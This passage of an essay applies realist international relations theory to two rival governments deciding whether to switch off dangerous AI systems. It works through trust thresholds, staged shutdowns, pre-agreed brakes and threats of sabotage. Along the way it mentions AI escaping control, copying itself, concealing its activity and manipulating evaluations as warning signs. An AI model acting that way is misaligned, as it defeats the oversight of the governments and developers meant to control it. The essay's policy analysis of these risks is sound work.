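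Speeches like this are weak evidence, since a government can make them whatever it intends, and the same government wants to lead in technology. The open models are stronger evidence, because a government that thought one secret breakthrough would decide the competition would be unlikely to encourage its companies to give away their best work. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories, hospitals and exports would gain little from being first to general AI and lose a lot from a general slowdown. It could therefore refuse a slowdown without planning to exploit the other side's restraint.

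Such a government might reject a slowdown in AI development but still agree to switch off a particular system. Gao would allow restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, and the AI that the two ministers now fear could well fit that description.

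## What should a side do if its rival may really prefer to continue?

Minister B may be frightened, but B may also want the lead. Offensive realists think A can never rule this out. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, said in a 2006 interview, *Conversations in International Relations*, that other states' future intentions are "simply unknowable", and that a state under attack has no emergency number to call. He accepts that states sometimes miss chances for peace as a result, but he thinks a state that hopes to survive has to compete for power anyway.

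Sebastian Rosato argues in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) that signals don't resolve uncertainty about a rival's intentions. Only a handful of officials know a great power's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. Aggressive states pretend to be peaceful, while peaceful ones may act tough to deter attackers. Great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, because cuts could leave them vulnerable and make them look weak. Even someone who reads today's government correctly can't know what the next one will want. Dodge and Hochberg apply this kind of pessimism to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026).

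A rare gesture can still be good evidence if aggressive states make it even less often than peaceful ones do, so Rosato's point about arms cuts proves less than it seems to.

### How sure does a side have to be?

Defensive realists agree that nobody can be certain of a rival's motives, but deny that this makes every rival equally suspect. Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, argues that states vary in how much they know about each other's motives, and that the security dilemma is milder when they know more. He thinks, for example, that western Europe and Japan didn't arm against the United States after the Cold War because they were confident that it had no hostile aims toward them. He notes that they may instead have thought it hopeless to oppose such a strong country. They were also its allies, and he considered China the major power least sure of American goals.

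Mearsheimer's argument is weaker in the two ministers' case because it rests on the assumption that continuing is the safe choice. That may be true of tanks, but it isn't true of an AI that its own government fears.

Suppose a government cares only about survival. Each running AI has some chance of escaping control and destroying both countries, independently of the other AI. A side that stops alone also has a 20 percent chance of being conquered by its rival. The table shows the government's chance of being destroyed or conquered in each outcome.

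| | Each AI has a 1% chance of disaster | Each AI has a 10% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop (M) | 0% | 0% |
| Continue alone (L) | 1% | 10% |
| Both continue (R) | 2% | 19% |
| Stop alone (E) | 21% | 28% |
| Trust threshold | 0.95 | 0.47 |

With the safer AI, Mearsheimer is practically right, since the government would have to be 95 percent sure that its rival would stop too. With the more dangerous one, it should stop even if it thinks the rival slightly more likely to continue than to stop. But if stopping alone brought a 60 percent chance of conquest, the government would have to be 82 percent sure even with the more dangerous AI. So a minister can accept everything Mearsheimer says about survival and still want to stop, if the danger from the AI is great enough compared with the danger of conquest.

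An offensive realist would advise A to keep its AI running, build a lead and treat B's offers as probable tricks. A defensive realist would first ask why B is continuing because, as Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor*, deterrence is the standard policy towards a greedy state but not an insecure one. (This is the choice between Jervis's deterrence and spiral models.)

Mearsheimer's second argument doesn't depend on whether states can judge each other's intentions. In *Realists as Idealists* (2011), he supposes that Glaser is right about how rational states should behave, but that many states in the past behaved recklessly instead. The first state to follow Glaser's advice would then be surrounded by reckless ones. To protect itself, it might have to seek more power and even consider preventive war. Mearsheimer writes that Glaser's only hope is to convince nearly every great power at about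 the same time. Two ministers do roughly this when they set a common date for a shutdown, though it sounds impossible for a whole theory of foreign policy.

Experts won't settle for A whether its rival really prefers to continue. In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded to an earlier article by Rosato in *International Security*. A decade later, in the same journal, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) debated how to find out what a rival wants in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*.

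### Two ways to be wrong

A can err by trusting a rival that wants the lead or by suspecting one that would have stopped. Suppose the payoffs that gave a trust threshold of 0.83 (M = 10, L = 8, R = 0 and E = −10) cover one month. Misplaced trust then leaves A worse off by 10 that month, and misplaced suspicion by only 2.

This comparison leaves out the later months. A trustworthy B that finds itself exposed will switch its AI back on, and from then on A gets 0 each month instead of 10. Over a year, A loses 2 in the first month and 110 in the other eleven if it wrongly suspects B. If it wrongly trusts B, it loses 10 once, provided it can restart after a month and has suffered no lasting harm. Trusting B no longer has the advantage if A might never recover.

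Misplaced trust is also easier to discover than misplaced suspicion. A minister who wrongly trusts B finds out when B's AI turns out to be running, but one who wrongly suspects B sees the same thing and takes it as confirmation. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause AI because "the Chinese won't pause". Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) offers a hopeful reading, in which Chinese cooperation could change his mind, and a gloomy one, in which it couldn't. Nobody finds out which reading is correct as long as neither country pauses.

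All this favours taking a first step, provided that A can survive being wrong about B. A small step limits both what A can lose and what B can gain if B cheats, and Jervis thought that both limits made cooperation more likely.

### A three-day shutdown

An AI that guards a country's networks may be hard to switch off partly, but the ministers can switch all of it off for a limited time. Suppose A's trust in B is 0.50. A announces that it will switch off its whole AI for a fixed period and then turn it back on, and invites B to do the same. If that goes well, they will move to a month-long shutdown that neither can cut short.

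The figures for how many rivals would join are invented. The losses assume that harm builds up evenly over the month.

| Length of first step | A's loss if B doesn't join | Trustworthy rivals that join | Untrustworthy rivals that join | A's trust if B joins | A's trust if B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Three days | 1 | 80% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
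| Fifteen days | 5 | 40% | 2% | 0.95 | 0.38 |

A one-hour shutdown barely changes A's trust, because governments that want the lead give up almost nothing by joining, and nearly all of them join. Agreeing to fifteen days would be very convincing, but most trustworthy rivals are too frightened to try it, so A would learn less from a refusal than it would if the rival refused three days.

Three days is enough to lift A's trust above the threshold of 0.83. If A had gone straight to the month-long shutdown, it would have had a 50 percent chance of losing 10, even if every trustworthy rival had joined. By starting with three days, A cuts that chance to 5 percent, in return for a 55 percent chance of losing 1. Over both stages A can expect to gain 3.4 on average, compared with nothing if it goes straight to a month. (This assumes that a trustworthy B that joins for three days also joins for the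 month.)

I am least comfortable with the 10 percent in the middle row. An untrustworthy B that values L at 14 gives up only 0.4 by joining for three days, and it could gain 14 by betraying A in the following month, so a patient government would join. Many of the untrustworthy players in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory didn't pretend, but A shouldn't count on a government being so careless. A would be wiser to make the next shutdown a week rather than a month, and to ask for a different kind of evidence, such as inspections, before giving up the ability to restart.

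If B could do lasting damage in three days, the step is also not small, and A needs some other protection for its networks before taking it.

Some steps carry hardly any risk. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. It thinks America might benefit from publishing even if China didn't, because Chinese systems would become less likely to escape. But Montgomery's objection applies here, because a government that wants the lead would also like its rival's AI to be controllable, so it might publish too. A should take such steps because they are useful in themselves, without expecting them to reassure B much.

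### Brakes agreed in advance

If A can't learn enough about B, A may be able to manage without trust. Governments that distrust each other still have to cooperate against money laundering, and Shlomit Wagman used to run Israel's authority for that work. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries stop arguing about how fast AI should move and agree on when to brake.

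Under one proposal, the rivals would choose warning signs beforehand, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in chip use. When the signs show that a dangerous ability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Because perfect verification is impossible, the aim is to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each side is better off complying.

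Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already objected to plans of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Armed forces want the abilities that would set off the alarm, such as hacking, so they are unlikely to stop when they get them. Without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on. Another difficulty is that many of the warning signs would appear first inside one side's laboratory, and a developer that knows an alarm will halt its work has a reason not to look for them.

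Wagman's plan is about development, but the ministers could use it for a running AI. They might agree to switch off both systems if either one tries to copy itself or conceals what it is doing. This would settle in advance who stops first, which a pair of conditional pledges leaves open. Agreeing first on what counts as dangerous would also help. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition, and points to a post in which the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition.

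I think this alternative to trust does the most to reassure a rival. A government that reports its own alarm and slows down while it is ahead has done something that a government bent on leading would hate to do. Signing the agreement would prove little, since an untrustworthy government might also sign.

### Threatening to slow the rival down

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress in AI, and offer to drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down.

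In the ministers' example, the threat is a penalty for continuing. Suppose throttling reduces B's payoff by 5 whenever B's AI is running. For a trustworthy B, L falls from 8 to 3 and R from 0 to −5, which lowers the trust threshold from 0.83 to 0.42. For a B that wants the lead, L falls from 14 to 9, so even that B would now prefer a joint stop, which gives it 10. It would still need to be 83 percent sure that A would stop before stopping itself.

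This effect occurs only if B believes that the throttling will end when B stops. If B expects A to keep throttling even after B stops, all four of B's payoffs fall by 5 and the threshold returns to 0.83. If throttling would also leave B weaker while its AI was off, the threshold would be higher still. A therefore still has to reassure B, because B must believe A's promise to relent as well as its threat.

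A Chinese official could now reasonably doubt that Washington would tighten its technology controls on schedule, or that it would lift them in return for restraint. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes US policy on these controls as divided between making deals with China and enforcing the rules strictly, with a middle course more likely than either.

Pressure may also strengthen a rival's drive to continue. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that tighter American controls deepen the shortage that drives China to acquire AI capabilities. Sun was criticising export controls generally rather than Goldstein and Salib's bargain, but if A has to carry out the threat in that bargain, it will be imposing an ordinary export control.

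Even if the threat works, A learns very little about B, because both kinds of government would have stopped under pressure. A would have its joint shutdown, but would have to keep the threat ready for as long as the shutdown lasted.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues go further, arguing that any state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They write about the race to build superintelligence, not about switching off systems that are already running.

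*Superintelligence Strategy* describes escalating attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI project. The state could start with spying, then move to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model while it trains, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally to missiles. According to the paper, the rival could hardly protect itself. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. Because sabotage is so much easier than defence, the paper treats deterrence through the threat of sabotage as the default, with no need for a lengthy treaty negotiation.

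*Superintelligence Strategy* leaves some room for reassurance. A state that could sabotage its rival's project has leverage to demand inspections instead, and the rival has a reason to show that a data centre is harmless. The paper suggests that AI inspectors might one day examine a site and report only whether it complies, which would ease the fear of giving away secrets. It also briefly mentions joint off-switches.

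Going first would be less dangerous for A if it had the power to disable B's AI. If that power raised E from −10 to −5, A's trust threshold would fall from 0.83 to 0.71. But A would have to be able to disable B's AI with its own AI switched off.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But it warns that if better surveillance and security made secret sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

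I think the damage to reassurance would start much earlier. To make the threat real, A has to put its spies and software inside B's systems in peacetime. B can't tell whether A means to use them only to stop a bid for dominance or to open an attack, particularly if the AI in question guards B's borders. If B responds by strengthening its defences, A may conclude that B is preparing to break out. Hendrycks and colleagues see this danger and suggest that rivals agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. But that agreement would require each government to trust the other to stay vulnerable, when neither trusts the other to switch off an AI.

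Sabotage also works better against an unfinished project, because wrecking a training run can delay the project by months, while a finished model may have copies elsewhere.

### More than two rivals

The more rivals A has, the surer it must be of each one. Suppose A needs to be 83 percent sure that everyone else will stop. If B is the only rival, being 90 percent sure of B is enough. If a minister C also has a dangerous AI, and A is 90 percent sure of each, the chance that both stop is only 81 percent. With five rivals, A would have to be more than 96 percent sure of each one. This assumes that their decisions are independent and that a single holdout ruins everything, which wouldn't be true of a small country with a weak system. Having several rivals also makes it hard to meet Mearsheimer's demand that everyone change course together.

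Sabotage has the opposite difficulty, because under MAIM any one rival that thinks a project too dangerous can attack it. If each of five rivals independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly attacking a harmless data centre, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one would do so.

The Center for American Progress observes that American and Chinese developers compete fiercely at home while their governments compete abroad. A government that wants to keep its promise has to stop all of its own developers, including any that would gain most by continuing while the others obeyed.

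### People who gain from distrust

Leaders change, which is one more reason to prefer short shutdowns that each government can renew. Even under one leader, a country's policy may not reflect what most of its officials want.

Mearsheimer summarises Jack Snyder's finding that reckless foreign policy is most common where powerful interest groups share control of a government and trade favours. With AI, the army might want to keep its targeting system, the intelligence service its hacking tools and a large company its contracts. Each might be glad to have the other two systems switched off. But if each backs the others in return for their support, all three stay on, and B's government behaves like one that prefers L to M.

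Such groups are also poor judges of reassuring signals. If A switches off its AI for three days, B's minister may hear about it from an agency whose budget depends on the threat from A. Smirnov's Soviet germ weapons programme was in much the same position as that agency when Nixon closed the American programme.

This weakens threats as well as promises. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their form of deterrence needs rational actors, so they would keep advanced chips away from rogue states and extremists. Mearsheimer points out that great powers can be reckless too, because domestic politics pushes them into risks that a careful state would avoid. A faction that profits from B's AI may persuade B to ignore a threat that would have stopped a more united government.

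Leaders' own interests can also favour stopping. In *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, Slenzok (2025) draws on the economics of politicians' private incentives to question the assumption that states always put survival first. A leader may care more about staying in office. The Center for American Progress thinks this concern could make the Chinese Communist Party more willing to talk, because an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's hold on power. It also suspects that the party worries more about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model than about China's own developers.

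A therefore has reason to find out who in B's government fears the AI and what those people would need to persuade their colleagues. A private assurance from A won't help them much if their colleagues call it a trick, but a shutdown that B's own technicians can check might.
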